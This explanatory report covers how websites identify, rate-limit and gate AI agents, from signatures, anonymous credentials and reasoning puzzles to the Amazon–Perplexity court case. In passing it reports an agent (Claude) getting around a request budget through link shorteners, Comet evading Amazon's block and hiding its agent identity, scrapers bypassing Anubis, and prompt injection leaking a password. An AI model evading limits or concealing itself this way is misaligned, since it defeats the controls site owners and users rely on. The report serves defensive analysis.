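Marro and colleagues built two tools to show that the idea is practical. One is a software library that reads the file and checks each action before the agent's browser performs it, so a forbidden click never reaches the site. The other turns instructions such as "don't let agents register an account" into rules for the relevant parts of a website. The tools are evidence that an agent can follow such a file, but the researchers didn't run a field trial, so there is no evidence yet that agents would follow it in practice or that it would reduce a site's load.

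The file has no effect on an agent whose developer ignores it. Marro and colleagues suspect that many agents would comply if they could, as the main search engines do with robots.txt. But the closest precedent is the fetchers that OpenAI and Google run for users, and these may ignore robots.txt. Marro and colleagues argue that a developer whose agents comply runs less risk of being blocked. That incentive works only if sites can recognise the compliant agents, which is a good reason to combine the file with signatures. A site could then record which operators follow its rules. IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) describes a complementary file in which the operator states its agent's purpose and the request rate to expect.

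Even full compliance might not prevent overload. If 10,000 agents each keep to ten clicks an hour, together they send about 28 requests a second, which would use up most of the spare capacity of the small service in the earlier example.

Written guidelines also give a site a new way to manipulate agents, so Marro and colleagues advise developers to treat the guidelines as untrusted text. An agent could safely follow many guidelines that only restrict what it does, but some restrictions would still work against its user. For example, a shop might forbid agents to compare its prices with other sellers'.

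### Valid credentials in the wrong hands

A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed the request. Meunier and Major note that it doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. It also doesn't show that a language model is involved. *Proof-of-Agentness* notes that a scripted program can use an authenticated agent identity too. Signing its requests would not have stopped the Comet browser that submitted a sign-up form every few seconds.

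The best reply is that a signature lets the site identify an operator over time and hold it responsible. The site can set a limit for each operator, keep a record of its behaviour and complain to the right company. This works for operators that care about their reputation, but a malicious operator can abandon its domain and start again under another, and Meunier and Major don't try to prevent that. Signatures are therefore much better for recognising operators a site already trusts than for keeping out those it has banned.

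Attackers can also steal credentials, such as the tokens that Moltbook exposed, and a stolen token works until it expires or the customer cancels it. Short lifetimes and low spending limits reduce the damage. A stronger remedy is to make the agent prove with each request that it also holds a private key, so that a stolen token is useless by itself. The OAuth group's July agenda included a proposal to do this with the kind of signature that Web Bot Auth uses.

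A stolen private key is worse, because a thief can use it to sign as the operator. The operator can remove the matching public key from its file, but sites may keep accepting the old key until they refresh their copies. In Meunier and Major's example, a copy lasts a day. At the pace of the October attack on the marketplace, a thief could make about 59,000 sign-in attempts in a day.

### Agents that don't sign

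An agent in an ordinary browser can look to a site like a normal signed-in customer. *The Bot-or-Human Question Has Stopped Working* (Worley, 2026) gives the example of the Gemini agent that Google has built into Chrome for paying US subscribers. Meunier and Major warn sites not to draw conclusions from a missing signature, because most requests, including those from people, don't have one.

Whether more agents sign their requests will depend on what they get in return. According to CHEQ, Shopify lets signed agents qualify for higher rate limits and certain actions. Sites that earn money from advertising or don't want agents to compare their prices have less reason to welcome agents. For these sites, a presentation on Google's reCAPTCHA to the IETF group was too optimistic in arguing that everyone's incentives are aligned because users want to automate tasks and sites want their business.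 Signing also makes an agent easier to block, which probably happened to Manus when it identified itself in the *FP-Agent* test. A site could also show a declared agent different content from what people see, although *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) found that content written for agents alone is rare.

Loosemore proposes protecting the action as well as checking the visitor. A spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the customer, a receipt and a way to undo the order work even if the site can't tell who is clicking. For purchases and account changes, these safeguards are the most dependable part of the proposal. They offer little protection against a flood of searches, because a site can't ask for confirmation before every page.

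### Small developers and private customers

A small developer can sign requests without anybody's permission, using keys published on its own domain and free software available in several programming languages. Being trusted is harder. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes a list of "signed agents" that must comply with the company's policy. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* objects that developers have to apply, reach a minimum amount of traffic and stay active to remain listed. A new agent may be unable to get enough traffic to qualify unless it is already on the list.

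Cloudflare's customers benefit from this filtering, and a site can choose to accept an operator that isn't listed. But a shop has little reason to do that for a developer it has never heard of. The lists that make the protocol useful may therefore favour large developers, even though small ones can use it too.

How much a signature reveals about a user depends on how many people share the key. OpenAI's signature reveals little about any one customer because many customers share it. If Alice runs her own agent and signs with a key on her own domain, every site the agent visits can recognise her. Meunier and Major advise against keys that represent a particular person, but the key of an agent with only one user effectively does. The IETF group is also discussing anonymous authentication for bots, which could let an agent show that it meets a condition without revealing whose it is.

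Evidence about the customer can also put her privacy and money at risk. If her Hashed User ID were the same at every shop, the shops could combine their records of her. A separate code for each shop would prevent that while still letting each one block an abusive account. The permission may also reveal too much, since a shop that sees "up to 1,000 dollars" in her token could try charging 990 dollars for the 940-dollar laptop. Her bank or card network could hold the limit instead and tell the shop only whether it approves the payment.

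## How can a platform limit agents without shutting them out?

An agent can prove whom it acts for and still send more requests than a shop can answer. The shop then needs a way to slow the agent down without preventing it from finishing the customer's task.

### What a rate limit guarantees

A rate limit is a cap on how many requests one client or account may make in a given time. Engineers often build it as a token bucket. Each client has a bucket that holds up to B permits and refills at r permits a second. A request uses one permit, and the server refuses requests while the bucket is empty. In t seconds a client can therefore get at most this many requests through:

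```
B + r × t
```

With B = 20 and r = 1, a client can send 20 requests at once and 80 in the first minute. The bucket size B lets somebody open several pages quickly, and the refill rate r limits the load over longer periods.

Honest agents can still work under such a limit. The commuter's 128 flight searches would take 108 seconds, and the roughly 1,800 searches behind the Etihad trip would take half an hour. A platform can also require several permits for a heavy request, such as a month-long fare calendar.

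The guarantee applies to each bucket, so somebody with k accounts gets k times as much:

```
k × (B + r × t)
```

A hundred accounts could send 8,000 requests in the first minute. The average owner on Moltbook has 88 accounts and could send about 7,000. Requests from honest users add up in the same way, so a platform also needs a limit on its total load.

The platform also has to decide what gets its own bucket. Network addresses are a poor choice for cloud agents because many customers share them. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) warns that a block meant for one attacker can hit every customer of the same AI company. A shared rate limit has a similar effect. If 10,000 customers shared one bucket with r = 1 request per second, each would average one request about every 2 hours and 47 minutes.

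Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) argues that a rate limit works only if it depends on something scarce that an attacker can't easily copy, such as a phone number, a paid subscription or an account in good standing. The difficulty is proving to a shop that a customer has one of these without revealing who the customer is.

### Counting requests without naming the customer

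An anonymous credential lets a client prove that it is within a limit without revealing whose client it is. The simplest kind is a batch of one-time passes, as in the Privacy Pass protocol. The client generates a random number and disguises it, the issuer signs the disguised number, and the client removes the disguise. This leaves the client with a valid signature on a number the issuer has never seen. A site accepts each number only once.

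Cloudflare suggests that AI companies could control how many passes each user gets, for example 100 an hour. A company that allowed too many would risk its reputation, because the issuer could stop trusting it. But a client can't safely use one pass at two sites, since the sites could compare their records. There is also no way to cancel a single user's remaining passes.

*Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026) specified ARC, which would have let one credential work at many sites. The credential contains a secret number k and allows N uses at each site. For each request, the client picks an unused number n below N and computes a tag from k + n and the site's name. It sends the tag with a mathematical proof that the tag comes from a valid credential. If the client uses the same n twice at one site, the tag is the same and the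 site refuses it.

The IETF working group abandoned ARC on 22 July 2026 because of a privacy problem. IETF's *Late binding with PQ unlinkability* (2026) explains that a quantum computer could recover k + n from a tag. Two tags from the same customer would give values less than N apart, so someone with old records could link that customer's visits. The group couldn't find an attractive version without this weakness.

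Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) work more like a prepaid card. The credential holds a balance that the site can't see. With each request, the client proves that enough credit remains, and the site returns a new credential with a lower balance. The site can deduct more for heavy or suspicious requests, or end the client's access by not returning a new credential. A credential works for only one request at a time, which Schlesinger counts as an advantage in *Anonymous Credit Tokens*. An agent that has to wait for a new credential after each request can't send fifty searches at once.

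The checks take some computing power. In Cloudflare's measurements, the server took about 1.8 milliseconds to check and renew an ACT credential. At the 683 requests a second in the earlier overload example, that would keep slightly more than one processor core busy.

Engineers from Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare have proposed a system in which one party vouches for a customer and another limits her (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026, *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture*). The party that vouches is called an anchor. Suppose a woman pays for a newspaper subscription, and the newspaper gives her browser an endorsement. A shop that trusts several anchors, including this newspaper, exchanges the endorsement for a credential with an adjustable balance. The shop learns that one of its anchors vouched for her, but not which one. It accepts each endorsement only once, so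 she can't reuse hers to restore her balance.

Her agent can use the same credential. The shop can't tell from it whether she or the agent is visiting, and if the agent misbehaves, her balance drops. This gives people a reason to choose careful agents, but someone who hijacks an agent through prompt injection could use up its owner's access.

The cost of attacking such a system depends on the easiest anchor to satisfy. Suppose each credential allows 100 requests an hour and needs a $5 subscription. The small service in the earlier examples can handle 34 more requests a second, or 122,400 an hour. An attacker would need 1,224 subscriptions to use up that capacity, at a cost of about $6,100, though the subscriptions would last a month and work at other sites too. If the service also trusts an anchor whose accounts cost a cent each, the attacker pays only about $12. The service can't give that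 anchor's users a lower starting limit, because it doesn't know which visitors they are. Mozilla therefore expects sites to set the starting limit to suit the weakest anchor and raise it for visitors who behave well.

Anonymity also makes other protections harder. In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) apply the same design to bots and acknowledge that it rules out lists of banned bots and audits of what a particular bot did. Patterns such as credential stuffing become harder to detect, and two clients can pool their allowances if they use different sites. They describe their draft as early work without significant security analysis.

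The best evidence from actual use comes from Apple, which has issued anonymous passes since 2022. Mozilla writes that these passes have shown that rate limits work for sites, but objects that the passes tie access to Apple's hardware and rules. Credentials that any site could issue are still being designed.

### Different limits for different agents

A platform might also give different agents different limits. Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Agent-First Web*, start from the principle that an agent should get the same access as the person it represents, "no more, no less". Each request would state which agent is calling, whom it represents and what the visit is for. The site would publish its terms in a file called agents.txt. Their example file contains four tiers:

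| Visitor | Terms |
| --- | --- |
| Agent for an anonymous person | Free, up to 100,000 tokens of text a day |
| Agent for a subscriber | The subscriber's access, with no daily limit |
| Training crawler | Needs a licence |
| Malicious bot | Blocked |

A subscriber wouldn't have to pay again for her agent's access. An OAuth token would let the agent use her subscription, but not for purposes such as training AI models. This is the most practical part of the proposal because many sites already use OAuth.

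The free tier of 100,000 tokens a day might be rather tight, since it covers 20 product pages if each takes 5,000 tokens. Bandara and colleagues cite a 67.6% reduction in tokens when pages are written for agents, without the layout code that browsers need. With that reduction, the free tier would cover about 60 pages a day.

The principle doesn't determine what the limit should be. Nobody had to set a limit on a person's searches, because people get tired. If a shop lets an agent load pages at the rate a tireless person could, one every three seconds, the agent gets 28,800 pages a day. If it allows only the ten searches a typical person makes, the commuter's agent can't finish its job.

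Text length is also a poor measure of load. A fare search may return a short answer after hundreds of calls to other systems, while a long product description may come straight from a cache. A travel site therefore takes a risk if it promises "no daily limit", even to paying subscribers.

The agents.txt proposal still relies partly on visitors' honesty, although Bandara and colleagues argue that, unlike robots.txt, it doesn't because the server enforces it. A signature can establish who operates an agent, but the operator still declares the agent's purpose, and a training crawler can declare "personal use". The site would have to detect the false declaration from the crawler's behaviour. The proposal hasn't been tested, so there is no evidence yet of how often operators would lie.

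### Making requests cheaper to answer

A platform can often serve the same customers with less work. In the laptop example, an agent might open a results page and then 20 product pages to read each laptop's weight. A structured interface could return all the weights, battery lives and prices in one response, replacing 21 requests with one. Agents have good reason to use such an interface because they finish sooner and read less text.

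An interface saves much less work when the answer itself takes a lot of computation. An airline still has to price a seat, whether it sends the result as a web page or as data. Burke's proposal to answer early searches with stored price ranges would reduce that work, as long as the agent asks for a live price before it buys.

When requests still exceed capacity, the server can refuse the least important ones early, before they use expensive systems. Engineers call this load shedding. In the earlier overload example, people sent 104 requests a second and agents 579, but the service could answer only 150. Suppose it answers everybody's requests from the first group and 30 a second from the second:

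```
people:            104 a second, all answered
agents:             30 of 579 a second answered  ≈  5%
average time:      1 / (150 − 134)  ≈  63 milliseconds
```

If a platform gave people priority over agents, people would hardly notice an overload, while most agents would have to wait. The platform would have to recognise the agents, however, because an agent it failed to detect would get the same priority as a person.

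Ranking requests by what they do avoids some of this problem. A server can answer payments and order changes before searches, whoever sends them. HUMAN found that 1.9% of agents' requests went to checkout pages. In this example that is 11 requests a second, so every agent that was ready to buy could get through. Attackers can send checkout requests too, but a shop can require a login and a valid basket for those.

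The server should also tell refused clients when to come back, so that they don't all retry at once.

### Charging for requests

A fee makes the sender of a search cover some of its cost. In July 2025 Cloudflare introduced a way for sites to charge AI crawlers for each page. Bandara and colleagues object to charging every agent this way, because a person could often read the same page for free. For paid content, they propose a price per million tokens, which AI companies already know how to bill.

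A small fee can separate careful agents from wasteful ones. Suppose sellers charge a fiftieth of a cent for each search, the invented cost used earlier:

| Task | Searches | Fee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compare the commuter's flights for eight weeks | 128 | 3 cents |
| Search a month of Etihad fares on four routes | About 1,800 | 36 cents |
| Repeat the commuter's search hourly at ten agencies for a week | 215,040 | $43 |

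Hardly anyone would decide against booking a flight over a 36-cent fee, but a user might reconsider a price watch that costs $43, or ask the agent to check once a day. A seller could deduct the fee from the ticket price, so that buyers pay nothing extra.

The same fee would do little to stop an attacker, who could fill the small service's spare capacity for about $24 an hour and might pay with a stolen card. The income does help a platform that can rent more servers, because the attacker is then paying for them. A small shop may spend more collecting tiny payments than it receives. A shop that charges for searches may also lose customers to one that doesn't.

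### Making the client solve a puzzle first

A throttling gate is a puzzle that a client must solve, at some cost, before a service answers it. No money changes hands, so the platform needs no payment system. Kumar and colleagues set out four conditions for a good gate:

- **Asymmetry:** the platform can create puzzles cheaply and check an answer instantly, but solving one is expensive.
- **Scalability:** it can produce billions of different puzzles at low running cost.
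- **Robustness:** attackers can't use shortcuts such as web searches, memorised answers or cheap human labour, and checking an answer doesn't expose the server to new attacks.
- **Compatibility:** the platform can adjust the difficulty, and agents that handle only text or run on weak hardware can still take part.

CAPTCHAs aren't robust, since models and paid workers can solve them, and they don't work for agents that use a text interface, since those agents can't view images.

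Proof of work replaces the picture with a calculation. The server sends some data, and the client looks for a number that, combined with the data, gives a hash starting with d zeros. If the hash is written in base 16, each attempt has a chance of 1 in 16^d, so the client needs 16^d attempts on average:

```
d = 4:  16⁴  =     65,536 attempts
d = 5:  16⁵  =  1,048,576 attempts
```

The server checks a puzzle's answer by calculating one hash, which takes far less work than finding the answer. But the puzzles favour whoever has the most computing power. Kumar and colleagues point out that attackers with graphics chips or botnets can solve them easily, while an agent without the right software can't solve them at all.

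Anubis, a free program that Xe Iaso launched in January 2025, puts such a puzzle in front of a website and is a good test of this argument. 404 Media's *The Open-Source Software Saving the Internet From AI Bot Scrapers* reports that it had almost 200,000 downloads by July 2025 and that its users include the desktop project GNOME and the video-software project FFmpeg.

Ramblings of a Tampa engineer (2026), a developer's blog, reports that Anubis issued about 468,000 challenges on one site in about six hours, and visitors solved 1,479 of them, or 0.3%. On the forum page *Traffic management and bot protection for the OAPEN Library and DOAB*, an Anubis user at the Finnish journal service Journal.fi says traffic fell by 60% to 70% and no visitors reported being blocked. Some people may have left without complaining, so the lack of complaints is weaker evidence than the drop in traffic.

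The bots probably failed because they couldn't run the puzzle's script, or because nobody had bothered to adapt them. The calculation itself can't explain their failure, because it takes so little processor time. Each solution on the developer's site took 367 milliseconds on average, so one processor could have solved all 468,000 challenges in about 48 hours. If an hour of processor time costs five cents, that would cost $2.40.

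Iaso writes in *Block AI scrapers with Anubis* that Anubis lets through any scraper that solves its challenge, because by then the scraper is "functionally a browser". Jonathan Corbet of the Linux news site LWN held off installing a tool like Anubis partly because he expected scraper operators to add code that solves the puzzles. This seems to have happened at the code-hosting site Codeberg, where crawlers began passing the challenge and then slowed the site badly, according to *Codeberg beset by AI bots that now bypass Anubis defense*, a short second-hand account.

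Users' agents don't need to learn anything, because their browsers run the script automatically. In tests between January and May 2026, Fayolle and colleagues found that Anubis stopped all three simple download programs. All six AI agents got through in every configuration tested, and so did the three scripted browsers. When a CAPTCHA, a robots.txt file and a filter on names were added, the CAPTCHA was responsible for stopping most of the agents.

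Anubis is a useful filter against simple crawlers and takes few resources to run. It leaves more capacity for people and agents, but it doesn't limit how much an agent does after it gets past the filter.

### Word puzzles for language models

Kumar and colleagues wanted a puzzle that would take an AI agent more than a fraction of a second to solve. Every such agent needs a language model, so their puzzles, which they call reasoning gates, are designed to make the model generate a lot of text.

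Several existing kinds of puzzle did not meet the conditions. Ordinary solver programs can answer logic problems. The server has to run a stranger's code to check a programming exercise. Experts have to write hard science questions, and an attacker may eventually learn the answers to a fixed set.

Their solution was a text version of a rebus. The platform picks a word and writes one clue for each letter. The solver answers the clues and joins the first letters of the answers. In one easy example, the clues are the epic about the siege of Troy, the layering of social classes, the simplest straight figure in geometry, an anthropologist's immersive research method, and the study of society. The answers are *Iliad*, stratification, line, ethnography, and sociology, so the word is "isles". Harder puzzles use longer words and more obscure clues.

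The platform prepares the puzzles in advance. A language model first writes sample puzzles, and a panel of weaker and stronger models tries them. Every model on the panel should solve an easy puzzle, and only the strongest should solve a hard one. If the results don't match this pattern, the writing model makes the next puzzle harder or easier. It then uses the successful examples as a guide to write a large collection from randomly chosen words and subjects. Another model discards puzzles that have no proper solution.

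When an agent arrives, the server picks a puzzle at random and compares the agent's reply with the stored answer. No language model judges the reply, so an attacker can't get in by manipulating one. The server can set several puzzles and admit an agent that solves enough of them.

The researchers compared how many tokens models used to write a puzzle and to solve it. OpenAI's o3-mini used about 4,900 tokens to write an extremely difficult puzzle, and DeepSeek R1 used 46,000 to reach the correct answer, a ratio the researchers give as 9.2. The average ratio was 6.4 for models that reason at length before answering and 5.2 for other models.

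They also compared agents with ten people who had no help from language models:

| Who tried | Access granted | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People without internet access | 2 of 10 | 11 min 30 s |
| People with internet access | 6 of 10 | 11 min |
| Agent on a website, using o3-mini | 10 of 10 | 2 min 35 s |
| Agent on a website, using o3 | 10 of 10 | 4 min 50 s |
| Agent through a program interface, using o3-mini | 10 of 10 | 30 s |
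| Agent through a program interface, using o3 | 10 of 10 | 17 s |

The gap between people and agents is clear, but their exact pass rates are uncertain. An agent that passes only 75% of the time would still pass ten times in a row in about 6% of such tests.

### Would a reasoning gate deter an attacker?

The ratio of 9.2 is for the model that used the most tokens, but an attacker would look for the one that could solve the puzzles with the fewest. On puzzles of mixed difficulty, GPT-4o was right 37% of the time and used about 400 tokens per attempt. If it could keep trying, it would need about 1,100 tokens per correct answer, less than a quarter of what o3-mini used to write one of the hardest puzzles. The comparison isn't exact, because GPT-4o solved none of the hard sample puzzles and a server can limit attempts. It still suggests that a gate reliably forces agents to use many tokens only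 when its puzzles are hard.

Difficult puzzles shut out honest agents that run on small models. Gemma 3-4b, which is small enough for a home computer, solved only 4% of the mixed puzzles without special preparation and 9% when given many solved examples. Even o3 solved only 30% of the hard sample puzzles. The platform can choose easier puzzles for agents that run on small models, as Kumar and colleagues intend, but attackers would then get the easier puzzles too.

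The price per request also depends on how often an agent must solve a puzzle to pass the gate. Suppose a solution takes 46,000 tokens at $1 per million, or 4.6 cents. If it opens the gate for an hour, the attacker can make 3,620 requests under the earlier rate limit, so the puzzle adds about a thousandth of a cent to each. That is negligible for an agent that already spends a tenth of a cent per step. A gate before every tenth request would add almost half a cent to each, but the customer's agent might then wait several minutes for every ten pages.

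The platform also pays to generate the puzzles. At the same price per token, a puzzle that takes 4,900 tokens to write costs half a cent, about 25 times the invented cost of a fare search. Someone could use up the collection by requesting puzzles without solving them. Reusing puzzles saves money, but it lets attackers collect the answers. Kumar and colleagues concede that current costs are higher than they would like and expect large companies to run gates as a service for smaller sites.

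People need a way around the gate, since many can't solve its puzzle in 11 minutes. Kumar and colleagues suggest exempting visitors who log in, use a second login factor or have a device that supports attestation. Attackers will claim this exemption too. If a fake account costs one cent and a puzzle costs 4.6 cents, a sensible attacker will buy the account, and the gate will protect the platform no better than its account checks do.

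Honest agents must solve a puzzle every time they pass the gate, and the work produces nothing useful. If 100,000 of them each used 46,000 tokens, they would generate 4.6 billion tokens of discarded reasoning. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge the energy use and suggest that future puzzles might do useful computing, but they haven't built a gate that does this.

All the models in the study date from the first half of 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may need fewer tokens to solve the puzzles, and each token may cost less. There appears to be no published test of reasoning gates on newer models and no record of a platform using such gates. The study is good evidence that agents can pass a gate that stops many people, but it doesn't establish that a gate would make a flood too expensive.

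### Limits inside the agent

The agent's maker can prevent many unnecessary requests before they reach a platform, and has a financial reason to do so. In the earlier examples, an agent's step cost a tenth of a cent and the search it triggered cost the platform a fiftieth of a cent, so the maker would save more than the platform on each step avoided.

A request budget is the most direct limit. Kiruba Shankar's agent could have stopped after 200 searches, shown him the best fare so far and asked whether to continue. The software that sends the requests has to enforce the budget, because a model might not follow a written instruction. Even then, the model may find a way around the limit, as Claude did with link-shortening services.

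An agent should also wait longer after each error. If the first wait is w seconds and each later one is twice as long, the wait before retry n is

```
w × 2^(n − 1)
```

With w = 1, the first six waits are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 seconds. If 10,000 agents can't reach a site and all retry every second, they send 10,000 requests a second and may keep the site down. Once the wait has doubled ten times, to about 17 minutes, they send only about ten requests a second, provided random delays spread them out. If the site has told the agents when to return, they should wait until then instead.

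Agents from the same maker can also share answers. The earlier 100,000 agents that each checked a price once an hour added 28 requests a second. If they were watching public prices for only 5,000 different trips, a shared cache that fetched each price hourly would add 1.4 requests a second. However, *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) warns that chatbots may keep using cached data after a site has taken it offline. Shops could reduce this problem by giving each price an expiry time, and the agent should always check the live price before paying.

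Finally, the maker needs a way to stop agents while they are working, whether by ending one task, suspending one customer's agent or halting all traffic to one site. The site's owner needs a working contact to request this, since delays like those Benjamin Flesch faced would be far too long when a server is failing.

These limits work only if the agent's maker wants them. A company that advertises the most thorough price search may set a generous budget, and a malicious user can remove the limits from open-source software. Platforms still need their own protection, but agents that follow the limits would trigger it less often.

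### Which measures to combine

A small shop should probably start by serving answers that take less computation, capping total requests and giving checkouts priority, because these measures help even when it can't tell who is visiting. Per-customer limits become more useful as accounts get harder to create in bulk. Reasoning gates are the least convincing option for now, since they hinder legitimate agents without clearly stopping a determined attacker.

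| Measure | What it stops | Who pays | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rate limit per account | Bursts and long runs from one account | Heavy users, in waiting time | One party opens many accounts |
| Anonymous credentials | Overuse by visitors the site can't name | The site, in computing; users, for the account or subscription behind them | Cheap anchors, and attackers who are harder to trace |
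| Access tiers | Excessive use by agents that declare themselves honestly | Sites that set up the system; commercial users who need a licence | Operators lie about their purpose |
| Structured interfaces and caching | Repeated and unnecessary work | The platform, to build and maintain them | Agents ignore them, or prices go out of date |
| Load shedding | Collapse of the most important functions | Clients whose requests the server refuses | Attackers imitate important requests |
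| Price per request | Wasteful searching | Users or agent makers | Stolen cards, payment costs and free competitors |
| Proof of work | Simple programs that can't run the script | Every visitor, in computing time | Any full browser solves it |
| Reasoning gate | Programs without a capable language model | Agents, and the platform that writes the puzzles | Attackers use cheap models or the exemption for people |
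| Limits inside agents | Runaway tasks and repeated retries | Makers, and users who wait longer | Makers or users remove them |

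## May a platform refuse a user's agent?

Rate limits, fees and puzzles suit a platform that is willing to serve agents on some terms, but Amazon wants to decide whether another company's shopping agent may use its store at all. Its dispute with Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser, led in August 2026 to the first ruling by a US federal appeals court on AI agents and hacking law, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The judges concluded that Amazon probably couldn't use that law against Perplexity, though they didn't conclude that Amazon has to let Comet in.

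### From a private warning to an injunction

SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Amazon asked Perplexity to stop using agents about a year before the lawsuit, and that Perplexity agreed but started again with its Comet browser. Comet's optional agent, the Assistant, can shop on Amazon through the customer's own account.

PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* gives Amazon's version of what followed. On 19 August 2025 Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep Comet out of customers' accounts, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got around it. Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, twice in September. On 31 October a lawyer for Amazon, Moez Kaba (2025), wrote in *Demand to Cease and Desist* that Perplexity had "persistently refused to operate transparently".

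Amazon sued in November, complaining mainly that Comet disguised itself by not sending a user-agent string that would have identified it as an agent. In a statement quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), Amazon called this trespass, even if it involved "code rather than a lockpick". Perplexity called Amazon's legal threats bullying. It argued that an agent has the same permissions as its user, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*.

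Perplexity had a practical reason not to label the Assistant. Judge Milan Smith writes in the appeals court's opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* (2026), that Amazon had told Srinivas before Comet's release that it wouldn't allow Perplexity's AI products in its store. An honest label would have let Amazon block the Assistant, and Perplexity could expect it to do so. The companies still dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string after Amazon had once identified and blocked the agent.

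On 9 March 2026, Maxine Chesney, a federal judge in California, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction (a temporary order that applies while a case continues) against Perplexity. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026) reports that Perplexity had to stop its Comet browser from making purchases on Amazon. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* adds that Perplexity had to destroy the Amazon data it had obtained and certify that it had complied.

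Judge Chesney found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering password-protected accounts with the customer's permission but without Amazon's. The judge had called the matter a close call at the hearing, and delayed the order for seven days so that Perplexity could appeal. The Ninth Circuit appeals court then suspended the order until it had decided the appeal, so the ban was in force only briefly, if at all.

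### Why the user is the one who "accesses" Amazon

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The three appeals judges considered only whether Perplexity had "accessed" Amazon's computers, and on 4 August they decided that it probably hadn't.

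The judges reasoned that the law applies to people and companies because it punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation. The Assistant is a tool and can't break this law itself, however advanced it is. They then had to decide whether Perplexity used that tool to access Amazon.

In an earlier case, the Supreme Court had described access as entering a computer system or a part of it. The Comet browser runs on the customer's computer and requests Amazon's pages from there. The Assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions but don't contact Amazon's servers. The panel concluded that the customer enters Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity doesn't enter them just by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

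The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in favour of the accused. The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, and courts interpret it the same way in civil lawsuits. If Perplexity were breaking it, a customer who asked Comet to buy batteries might be guilty of helping. The judges doubted that Congress had intended this. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed too, because that law also requires a person to cause the access.

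The lenity argument is more convincing than the server argument. A botnet's operator also sends instructions to other people's computers, which then contact the victim, and few people would accept that the operator accessed nothing. Comet differs mainly because its users asked for the visit, so the route the data take can't explain the result on its own.

Neither main precedent fitted well. In 2016 the same court had held the company Power Ventures liable for causing messages to be sent on Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, although users had agreed to share the promotion. Smith distinguishes that case partly because the judges assumed there was access without discussing it. In the other case, the browser extension UpVoice passively recorded data that Facebook had already sent to the extension's users. A district court refused to treat this as access, but the Assistant does more than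 record data.

McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, recalls calling Chesney's ruling "a shockingly poor effort". That is harsh, since the Power Ventures decision gave Chesney some support. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, thinks the appeals ruling is right on both the law and the technology. EFF is not a neutral observer, because the judges took their description of Comet from a brief it filed with Mozilla and others.

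### Amazon's evidence of harm

To keep the injunction, Amazon also had to show that it was likely to suffer harm that money couldn't later repair. It argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price, delivery method or product, so customers would have a worse experience and think less of Amazon. The judges found this too indirect, partly because customers who choose to use an agent may blame the agent.

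Amazon's security evidence was also limited. Perplexity said that Amazon's expert hadn't fully reproduced the risks that other researchers reported, and that Perplexity had since dealt with them. Only one of the risks in the expert's statement involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon.

The judges accepted that the statement gave some support to the claim that Comet could create security risks, so they didn't find that the browser was safe. Other evidence of danger comes from outside the case, such as the prompt injection that made Comet leak a one-time password. Amazon may have a stronger argument at trial, particularly if it can connect such an attack to its own store.

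### The September refusal and Amazon's next moves

Later in August Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), so the August ruling stands.

Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter a great deal because the judges limited their ruling to the evidence before them. They left open whether, on other facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant closely enough that Perplexity itself would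 be accessing Amazon. No court appears to have ruled on the amended complaint yet.

Amazon had also started blocking Meta's agent Muse on the evening of 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Muse users saw a message saying that an unauthorised AI agent was violating the store's Conditions of Use. Constantin notes that both moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law.

### What the ruling leaves open

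Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) says the decision may give AI developers "a measure of protection". Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, reads the ruling as covering agents on a shopper's own machine, so the protection may be weaker for agents that run in the cloud. Muse runs on Meta's computers, which do contact Amazon's. A court could still decide that the customer is the one using Amazon's computers, but it would need a different argument from the one about Perplexity's servers.

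This affects a large part of agent traffic. ChatGPT's cloud browser and Muse together sent about 80% of the agentic-browser requests that DataDome counted in September. Their true share is probably lower, because cloud agents are easier to recognise.

Smith also writes in a footnote that the outcome doesn't impair Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service for users. Amazon could therefore still suspend a customer who sends an agent, but it would lose that customer's business. Acting against the agent's maker would be harder, because unless the maker has accepted the terms itself, Amazon might have to argue that the maker wrongly induced customers to break them. That would be a tort claim, and the panel didn't address tort claims.

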